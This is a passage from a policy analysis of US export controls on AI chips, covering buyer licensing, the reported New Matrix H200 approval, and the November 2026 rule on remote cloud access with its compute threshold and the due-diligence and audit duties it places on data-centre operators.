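A licence requirement is most useful when an honest exporter deals with a dishonest buyer. Super Micro's compliance staff already had doubts about Company-1, and prosecutors allege that senior colleagues worked to lift the holds. Those colleagues would have found it much harder to influence a licence officer in Washington. The officer could also have asked for evidence of the power supply before the first large shipment, when no replica servers existed.

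In the ALX, Janford and Earthmade cases, the exporter was the alleged diverter. A company willing to invent an end user can name it on a licence application, or skip the application and mislabel the servers. A country-wide licence requirement would still help prosecutors, who would need to prove only that the exporter sent controlled servers to Malaysia and knew it needed a licence, not what happened to the servers afterwards. Customs officers could stop any declared AI server that lacked a licence or a claim to an exemption. Correctly labelled goods would become riskier to smuggle, so diverters would have more reason to mislabel them, as Hao Global did.

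### An approved company with an empty office

Sellers still need to screen buyers even if BIS reviews every buyer in a country, because the licensing officer has to answer the same questions about the buyer, often using documents that the seller and the buyer supply. An H200 approval reported in November 2026 suggests that such reviews can go badly wrong.

*Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times report of 7 November that The Business Times reprinted the next day, describes a visit to the Beijing address of New Matrix, a company founded 17 months earlier that Commerce had cleared to assemble H200s into servers. The reporters found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the park's property managers had no record of it. According to Chinese corporate records, the company's owners have ties to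 a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

*NYT* (2026), Times of AI's summary of the report, identifies the fund as Wise Road and New Matrix as the second such company the New York Times had found. In September, the newspaper had reported that an office at Maginfra appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

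Some retellings omit New Matrix's reported role as an assembler. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes both companies as approved purchasers, and Mills writes of approved sales to New Matrix. The Times also refers to a sale, but it first describes New Matrix's role as assembling the chips into computers. The final users may therefore have been other companies that BIS had reviewed separately. This isn't very reassuring, since an assembler can handle chips for several customers and could easily send some elsewhere.

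The report does not prove that New Matrix diverted anything. The reporters saw the office months after the approval, and a company could register an empty office but assemble servers at a factory. "Ties" between owners may fall well short of the 50 percent ownership that the suspended Affiliates Rule would require. But BIS's guidance tells sellers to be wary of a new company with little online presence and an address they cannot confirm. A private distributor that shipped to New Matrix on this evidence would have had trouble explaining why it saw no red flag.

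A BIS spokesman told the Times that the agency carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The House committee also says that Nvidia's applications proposed to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Mast opposes the sales, and "possible" is a significant qualification, but unlike most critics, his committee had the applications.

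A licence can also make the seller less careful. Nvidia could reasonably think a government with access to intelligence reports had checked New Matrix more thoroughly than Nvidia could. BIS might assume that Nvidia knew its own partners. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she doubted either was doing the necessary due diligence.

### How good the officers have to be

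The formula for list screening needs only new factors to describe a country rule:

**share stopped = share of diverters who apply × share that officers recognise × share of those that BIS refuses**

The percentages below are invented. The first row repeats the earlier starting point, in which 10 percent of diverters were on a list and good software stopped 9.5 percent of all diverters.

| Scenario | Diverters who apply | Recognised | Refused | Stopped |
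|---|---|---|---|---|
| List search alone | – | – | – | 9.5% |
| Country rule, careful officers | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Country rule, hurried officers | 60% | 15% | 100% | 9% |
| Careful officers under pressure to approve | 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% |
| Careful officers, but most diverters go elsewhere | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |

If 60 percent of diverters apply for a licence, officers have to recognise only about one in six of them to match the list search. That should be easy for an officer who can telephone a utility or send an inspector, but hard for one who only compares the applicant's name with the Entity List, because that check would find only the diverters the seller's software had already found.

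The table assumes that every diverter who does not apply succeeds. In practice some would give up, and others would pay more for a longer route. Like the list formula, the table counts customers instead of chips, so BIS could stop a larger share of the chips than the table shows by spending most of its time on the largest orders.

### Staff, money and delay

M's single order is worth $160 million, compared with the $191 million Congress gave BIS for all its work in the 2024 fiscal year, including licensing and enforcement.

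Nobody knows yet how many applications the five countries will produce. If there are 3,000 a year and each takes five hours across all the departments involved, reviewing them would take 15,000 hours, or the working time of about nine people. If each review took 40 hours, enough to trace owners, check a power contract and arrange some visits, it would take 75 people. The departments could probably staff the five-hour reviews, but with reviews that short they would approve another New Matrix.

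The BIS spokesman answered the Times by citing $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026. Those officers should help BIS investigate diversions and inspect data centres, but they don't reduce the licensing staff's workload unless BIS assigns them to check applicants before approval.

BIS also did not design the five-country requirement it will administer. It announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury has long experience of sanctions, but BIS will have to find the officers to administer the requirement.

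Waiting for a licence costs lawful buyers money. If a server has a useful life of five years, a 90-day delay uses up about 5 percent of that life, worth roughly $8 million on M's order. The buyer loses less if the reseller applies while the servers are still in production, since large orders often take months to fill. A delay is harder on a small company than a large one, because the small company may be paying rent on an empty building and cannot use chips from another site in the meantime. An American competitor in the same city can have its servers delivered without a licence.

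BIS could reduce the delay by approving a buyer once for a series of deliveries, subject to a quantity limit and regular inspections. This would also leave officers more time for companies they have never heard of.

### Routes through other countries

When BIS extended the licence requirement in 2023, it left out Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, the transit countries named in the later cases. One would expect this if diverters choose countries without a licence requirement, but it is weak evidence by itself. Singapore and Malaysia also have large electronics and data-centre industries, so smugglers might have used them anyway.

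Under the November rule, M can still order 400 servers to its original address in Manila without a licence, because the Philippines is not on the list of five. BIS can add the Philippines, but a diverter can register a company in another country within a few weeks. Building a data centre takes longer, and a sudden rise in orders from a country with little spare electricity would be easy to spot. A diverter that plans to repack the servers in a warehouse does not need a data centre, but it does need to make one look plausible.

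A worldwide licence requirement would leave diverters no uncovered country to move to. The Diffusion Rule took this approach, and many governments disliked it for the same reason. The narrower November rule burdens fewer partners but gives diverters more alternatives.

BIS tries to deal with this by threatening countries that tolerate evasion. It mentions import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system and Entity List designations. The threats may persuade a government to inspect warehouses more often, but they may also make it less willing to share what it finds if evidence of smuggling could lead to new restrictions.

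Malaysia had already started requiring its own permits for the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2025. If BIS wants other governments to follow, it should say how Malaysia could get off the list of five. The rule's published summary describes penalties for tolerating evasion but no reward for stopping it.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

A buyer that cannot get an American chip may buy a Chinese one. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of China's market for AI accelerator servers fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese companies held 41 percent. The US controls were in place over the same period, and a guaranteed domestic market has surely helped Huawei and its competitors.

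American licensing alone is unlikely to explain the lack of H200 deliveries to China in 2026. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but none had received any. Beijing had told its technology companies to pause their orders, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more buyers had licences by July, but deliveries were still negligible.

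In August, Beijing began admitting some H200s case by case. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. So China has its own country-wide licence requirement for the chip, which has at times been stricter than the US one.

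Times of AI cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November. The figure is secondhand and hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony in July that there had been "very few" shipments, unless deliveries rose sharply afterwards. If it is right, BIS would consider chips equal to about two-thirds of those approved by May to have already arrived in China, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, even though Chinese customs had not let them into the mainland. Nvidia told Reuters that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

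Refusing licences will speed up China's chip industry less than Nvidia suggests, because Beijing is already protecting that industry. The risk may be greater in Malaysia or Brazil, where governments have no such policy and a data-centre operator may buy whichever chips arrive first.

### The arguments for lists, country rules and tracking

Jensen Huang has called for "extremely selective" controls, according to Mills. Supporters of narrow lists can point to the distributor with 10,000 customers and 20 diverters. A licence requirement covering all of them delays 9,980 honest companies along with the 20 diverters, some of whom will lie to the licensing officer as they lied to the seller. A listing can rest on evidence about a particular company, and it makes the government's suspicion of that company public. Sales to everyone else pay for American research and keep foreign engineers working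 with American software.

The AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would give Congress more control over exports of the most powerful chips, would use a list for weaker ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD could send their H20 and MI308 chips to buyers in adversary countries without a licence, unless the US had blacklisted those buyers. A list is reasonable here if these chips are weak enough that a mistake does little harm, but it is a poor way to control chips that the government wants to keep out of a country altogether.

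Supporters of country rules point out that a diverter can replace a listed company with a new one within days. The government took more than a year to list Megaspeed after questioning its chief executive. Under a country rule, Megaspeed's sellers would have had to apply for licences from the start, and BIS could have stopped the sales by leaving the applications unanswered. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

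The case for a country-wide licence requirement is strong for AI servers because the trade is concentrated in large orders. At the prices used here, one order can be worth as much as a government agency's budget, so a few thousand reviews could cover most of the value at risk. A similar rule for the cheap chips in Russian weapons would overwhelm BIS with applications. But the case holds only if officials want to refuse doubtful buyers, and the H200 approvals suggest that whether they do depends on who is in office and what else the government wants from Beijing.

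Supporters of tracking object that lists and licences both rely on what somebody says before the chips leave. When his committee approved the Chip Security Act, Mast said that if the US is going to export advanced chips, it has to be confident that the Chinese military will not get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). A location check would test whether M's servers were still in Kuala Lumpur without anyone having to judge M's honesty. It could also reduce the pressure on licensing officers, who could approve 70 servers for a doubtful buyer and check whether they stayed in place before approving the other 330.

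Tracking cannot recover a diverted server, and a chip that stops responding might be broken, switched off or diverted to China. Someone must have the right to investigate, and the buyer must have something to lose. A licence can provide both by making inspections a condition of the first delivery and a good record a condition of the next. Tracking is therefore more valuable under a country-wide licence requirement than under a list, where a buyer that has received its whole order has few remaining obligations to BIS.

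## Customers who rent the chips remotely

A location check could confirm that M's servers were still in Kuala Lumpur, but it could not show who was using them. A company in Shanghai could train an AI model on them over the internet, and a site inspector would still find every server in place.

Chinese companies rent computing power abroad on a large scale. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that foreign computing power makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is in Southeast Asia. If that share and the 2026 estimate are right, the region's data centres supply roughly 15 percent of all the computing power China uses.

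Garcia Herrero calculates that 32 percent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known links to Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. These estimates are rough because there is no public data on who rents what.

### Why rules for shipments did not cover renting

The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a licence requirement normally applies when somebody sends one of these abroad or passes it to a new user. Computing time, by contrast, is a service. According to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also did not consider a program exported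 if a foreign customer ran it on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code, licence key or controlled technology.

As a result, sending one AI server to Shanghai needed a licence, but renting a thousand servers in Johor to the same Shanghai company usually did not. Even a match on the Entity List made little difference, because a listing restricts the items a party may receive and a cloud customer receives none. (Treasury sanctions do cover services, so an American provider could not rent to a company on the SDN List.)

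### Earlier attempts to cover cloud customers

In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. A provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment and contact details, and IP addresses, and make its foreign resellers do the same. It would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The proposal would have placed no duties on an independent Malaysian provider.

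BIS had more influence over foreign providers that wanted American chips. In autumn 2024, it opened its Validated End-User programme to AI data centres. The programme lets approved foreign companies receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). But the programme was voluntary, and a provider in a country without a licence requirement had little reason to join.

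A provision of the AI Diffusion Rule would have required buyers to sign a certification that also covered renting out computing power, according to JD Supra. For shipments totalling more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have had to receive the certification before the first delivery.

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule and issued a policy statement on training AI models. It warned that a seller might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if the seller knew that the provider would train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Few sellers would learn of such a purpose. A Chinese company could still rent the chips in Malaysia to train a commercial chatbot.

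BIS set stricter screening rules for H200s sold to China itself. Under the January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026), the company receiving the chips must screen its remote users. The licence applicant must list any remote users who are located in China, Macau, Russia or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. For a few months, BIS therefore required more information about the remote users of an approved data centre in Beijing than about those of most data centres in Johor.

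### The Remote Access Security Act

The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS control remote access by adding it to the activities covered by the 2018 export control law. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an American-controlled item in another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes both negligent and deliberate access, but the bill does not lower the standard for a criminal conviction. Commerce would have to brief two congressional committees on planned regulations but would not need their approval.

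The bill would let the government require licences for foreign entities' remote access to controlled items, but BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and amounts of computing to cover. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting such access without a licence, which makes the restriction sound more automatic than it is.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill as still in committee. The House bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

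### What the November 2026 rule requires

Without that power, BIS applied the new control to the chips. Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer a controlled AI chip or server if the party doing so knows that it is for a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

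The control applies wherever the data centre is, so the Lisbon reseller now has to ask the Portuguese operator about its computing customers. Deliberately not asking is no defence under the EAR's definition of knowledge. The control also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company indirectly. Morrison Foerster explains that a seller also cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content.

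The rule requires a licence only for larger rentals of American AI chips, and BIS will review applications case by case. It is therefore not a ban, though Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes it as a move to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips.

Suppose the Portuguese operator bought its chips for European customers and starts renting them to Chinese customers a year later. The EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. The operator therefore needs its own licence before it exceeds the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever has the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale. A company that buys a second-hand data centre therefore has the same duty.

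A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". The government can also take 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied on 5 December might not get an answer until 5 March, after the deadline.

BIS's threat of future restrictions suggests it doubts that its present powers cover existing rentals. An operator that only continues an existing rental exports nothing and may not be making a new transfer either, so BIS relies on the operator's need for more chips. The threat should work on a company that plans to expand, but less well on one that already has all the servers it wants. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the continuing service directly.

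The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS judges that they do not pose the same security threat. But a company may both run these systems and develop general-purpose AI models, as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, does. Garcia Herrero reports that two of the largest data-centre operators in Southeast Asia have ties to China mainly through ByteDance. Whether these operators need a licence may depend on what ByteDance does with each group of chips.

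### How many chips make 12 million TPP

Under the EAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so a data centre can provide at most 758 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding it.

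| Nvidia chip | Operations per second | TPP per chip | Most chips without exceeding the threshold | Most full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 | 989 trillion at 16 bits | 15,824 | 758 | 94 |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so the same limit applies. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. As chips get faster, a fixed threshold covers fewer of them, and BIS will have to decide whether to raise it.

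The threshold is low for the industry. At the 14 kilowatts per server in the earlier examples, 94 servers draw about 1.3 megawatts, and M's order of 400 H100 servers would come to more than four times the threshold. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. But only computing power for companies from the restricted countries counts towards the total, so a very large data centre with no such customers is not covered.

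TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer who rents 758 H100s for a year does far more computing than one who rents 1,000 for a day, but only the second exceeds 12 million TPP.

BIS's description leaves some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer or to the whole data centre. One sentence refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, and another to computing power for "companies". Under the first reading, three unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same building, but under the second, their combined 2,100 chips would be nearly three times the limit. Morrison Foerster's summary supports the second reading, and a cautious operator should count these customers' chips together until BIS clarifies the rule.

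The operator may also have to count several sites together, because "linked data centers" share one threshold. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two halls that run as one cloud would normally qualify, even if 300 kilometres apart.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a licence was already required to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China or the other restricted countries. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that such companies used remotely. Wiley says that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have required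 a licence.

The disagreement may be over who counts as the end user of a rented chip. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives an item and ultimately uses it. A Shanghai company that rents time on chips in Lisbon uses them but does not receive them, so the operator appears to be the end user.

BIS's position is more plausible if the Shanghai company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them for their whole working life. The operator would then legally own the servers but do little more than house them. The older requirement is much harder to apply to ordinary rentals, in which customers come and go. BIS had said twice that cloud computing was outside the EAR, and a provider could reasonably rely on that. The 90-day period also makes more sense if BIS thought that at least some existing services were lawful.

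If an earlier shipment needed a licence and did not have one, General Prohibition Ten could apply to anyone who knowingly services or finances the servers now. Garcia Herrero puts syndicated lending to data centres in Southeast Asia at $48 billion since 2023, so how BIS treats the older deployments matters to many banks as well as to the operators.

### What the provider has to find out

Suppose the Portuguese operator has 1,200 H100s in Lisbon and Porto, and runs the two halls as one cloud. It has four customers.

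| Customer | H100s rented | Hall | Headquarters of ultimate parent | Declared use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games studio in Dublin | 300 | Lisbon | Shanghai | Training game characters |
| Online shop in Madrid | 250 | Porto | Shenzhen | Recommending products |
| Computing reseller in Tallinn | 400 | Lisbon | Tallinn | Resale |
| Hospital group | 100 | Porto | Porto | Reading scans |

The operator first has to identify each customer. It can see the contract, the company number, the paying bank account and the IP addresses from which people log in. The IP addresses are weaker evidence, since a user in Shenzhen can connect through a server in Madrid, and a Portuguese employee may log in while travelling in China. The operator should also search the restricted-party lists, mainly because a match would be a reason to look more closely.

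The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the operator to have a legal basis for collecting the names of directors and shareholders. An American regulation does not count as a legal obligation for this purpose, but the operator could probably rely on its legitimate interest in continuing to buy chips. It would still have to collect only what it needs, and it would need a separate justification for sending the details to BIS.

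Next, the operator has to trace the customer's ultimate parent. Nominee shareholders and unclear headquarters make this difficult, as they do for sellers of hardware. BIS expects data centres to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, which is broader than the headquarters test for whether a customer counts as a company from one of those countries. A 10 percent Chinese shareholder would normally not make the Tallinn reseller a Chinese company, but BIS still expects the operator to find out about the stake.

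Cloud providers often have thousands of small customers who sign up with a credit card. They could reasonably ask for full ownership documents only from customers who rent, say, 50 chips or more. Smaller customers from restricted countries could together exceed the threshold with H100s only if at least 16 of them were active at once, and providers could watch for that with simpler checks.

The operator can then add up the use from its billing records, which makes this the easiest step. The studio and the shop together rent 550 H100s, or 8.7 million TPP, which leaves room for another 208 chips under the licensing threshold. If more than 208 of the reseller's 400 chips serve Chinese-headquartered companies, the operator needs a licence.

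Small differences in the facts can change the result. If the shop uses its chips only to recommend products, and BIS agrees that exempt chips do not count towards the total, the operator stays below the limit even if all the reseller's users are Chinese (300 + 400 = 700 chips). The same is true if the Lisbon and Porto halls are not linked, because Lisbon would have at most 700 such chips and Porto 250.

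Exceeding the threshold could also mean that a server bought for the hospital needs a licence. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, chips need a licence if they will be used in a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, whichever customer gets the new chips. The firm advises operators to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese-headquartered companies separate.

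### Comparing declared use with observed use

The operator also has to check whether the shop really uses the chips it rents to recommend products. How much the operator can see depends mostly on what it rents out.

| Arrangement | What the provider can normally see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Space for the customer's own servers | Power use, amount of network traffic, visitors to the building | The software, the data and often the remote users |
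| Whole servers | The above, plus the number of chips, hours rented and condition of the hardware | The software and the data |
| Virtual machines (shares of a server) | The above, plus how hard each machine is working | The purpose of the work, unless the customer explains it |
| Access to a model that the provider runs | The customer's requests and the model's answers | What the customer does with the answers |

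The first arrangement is common in Southeast Asia, where the problem is greatest. Garcia Herrero reports that 84 percent of data-centre capacity there is in buildings that rent out space, and 16 percent is in data centres that companies built for themselves. The owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the remote user can then be three different companies. According to the New York Times, Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that Malaysia is preparing an advisory for data-centre operators.

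Patterns of use can help even if the provider cannot read the customer's data. A system that recommends products is busiest when people are shopping, while training a large language model usually keeps hundreds of chips close to full power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. If the Madrid shop's chips were as busy at four in the morning as on a Saturday afternoon, the provider should ask why. There might be a legitimate reason, because recommender systems also need training.

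Reading the customer's data would settle the question, but most cloud contracts let the provider do this only for narrow purposes, such as fixing a fault or complying with the law. Hospitals and banks would not use a provider that inspected everything. Some customers also encrypt their data while the chip processes it, so the provider could not read it even with permission. A contract could instead require customers from restricted countries to log their large training runs and show the log to an auditor on request.

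### Resale, and audits of the computing power supplied

The Tallinn reseller is the operator's biggest problem, because the operator has no contract with the reseller's users. The operator can require the reseller to identify each large user and its ultimate parent, allow audits, and put the same terms in its own contracts. This is better than refusing resale altogether, because resellers bring in many small customers whom the operator could not easily find itself. The operator can also look for signs that the reseller's declarations are false. If the reseller names 40 small users in Estonia but one company in Hong Kong pays nearly all the reseller's bills, the operator has a red flag to resolve.

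Customers can also resell access to the chips they rent. The Dublin studio might have rented 300 chips to use 50 itself and rent the other 250 to another company. The operator may see signs of this, such as many new accounts, logins from an unfamiliar company or work unrelated to games. It will see much less if the studio runs the other company's jobs through its own account.

An outside auditor could check the operator as well as its customers. The auditor could start by comparing the number of chips installed with the number on the invoices. The four customers rent 1,050 of the 1,200 H100s, so if the operator says 50 are idle, it still has to account for the other 100. The auditor could then check the claimed idle time against power records, since a busy chip draws far more electricity than an idle one. Finally, the auditor could choose a few customers and trace their owners independently.

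This kind of audit seems more useful against a dishonest customer than Avellar and Grunewald's "medium" rating suggests, because invoices, power use and logins come from different systems and the customer controls none of them. It is weaker against a dishonest operator, who controls all three. To protect confidential business information, the auditor could give BIS only totals by country of headquarters and withhold customers' names unless something looked wrong.

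### What the rule leaves out

Wiley concludes that the November rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing but does not overturn it. Much remote use therefore remains lawful or hard to detect. The table compares three ways the government could respond.

| Remaining gap | Would a restricted-party list help? | Would a headquarters test help? | Would a usage audit help? |
|---|---|---|---|
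| Use below the threshold | Yes, against named companies, if listings covered computing services | Yes, with a lower threshold | Little, except to confirm the amount |
| Use spread over unconnected providers | Only against named companies | Only if somebody adds up all the providers' figures | Only if auditors share their figures |
| Resellers and nominee customers | Little, because a customer can change its name | Little, if the true parent stays hidden | Yes |
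| Access to finished models | Yes, against named accounts | Yes, against openly Chinese companies | Partly, by detecting large-scale copying |
| Data centres inside the United States | Partly, through Treasury sanctions | Yes, but BIS would probably need a new law | Yes, with the same new law |
| Data centres without US-controlled chips | Hardly | No | No, unless the operator agrees |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which have the same processing speed as H100s but slower connections between chips. At that rate, a customer with 758 H100s could train a similar model in about five months. Newer models may need much more computing power, but the threshold still allows Chinese companies to do more than minor experiments. BIS could lower it, but providers that serve ordinary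 Chinese businesses would then have to submit more licence applications.

Extending the Entity List to computing services would target the most worrying customers more precisely. A provider that complied could not rent even one chip to a listed Chinese military university, but could still rent several hundred to an unlisted Chinese carmaker. But the university could ask a middleman to open the account. Buyers of hardware already use middlemen, and renting through one is easier than buying through one because there is nothing to smuggle.

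A company that rented 758 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers could use 7,580 chips, and no provider would need a licence or know about the other nine. The company would struggle to train one large model across ten sites, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. It could more easily run finished models or try out many smaller ones. To detect this, BIS would need every provider to report how much computing power it supplies to each ultimate parent, and would then have to add up the reports. Providers, particularly those in countries with strict privacy laws, might object to giving a foreign government a list of their customers.

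Audits can help most with hidden customers. Checking a customer against a list or by its headquarters only covers the company that the provider has identified, and a Singapore start-up with a nominee shareholder passes both tests. An auditor could ask why a start-up with six employees was paying for 700 chips, who was logging in, and where the money came from. A seller should have asked similar questions about M's $160 million order. Unlike a seller, who has no such power after delivery, a cloud provider can ask them every month and switch off the service if the answers are poor.

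A Chinese company may not need to rent chips if it can use someone else's model. It can pay for access to an American model or download a published one. It can also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation and takes far less computing power than training from scratch. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removes that control. A customer who lawfully trains a model in Lisbon can therefore normally send it to Shanghai.

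Some developers voluntarily apply a kind of headquarters test. Since September 2025, Anthropic, an American AI company, has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms headquartered in China and other unsupported countries. Such a test blocks openly Chinese companies, but individual accounts and resellers can still get through. The developer can watch for accounts that send unusually large numbers of systematic questions, which may be a sign of distillation, but it can't monitor use this way once a model is available to download.

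The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and selling a server to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, whereas the 2026 rule mainly makes foreign data centres do so. The Remote Access Security Act could cover both American and foreign data centres, because it would apply to a foreign person's use of a controlled chip wherever the chip was.

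Finally, a data centre could install Chinese chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate the EAR, because their makers had probably used American technology without a licence. But a provider in a country friendly to China may never buy anything from the United States. A listing would then do it little harm, and BIS could not insist on an audit. For now, the chips' weaker performance is a bigger obstacle. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a competing chip from Cambricon perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100. Matching 758 H100s would therefore take roughly 1,700 to 3,000 of them, and the factories that could make these chips also have to supply phone and car companies.
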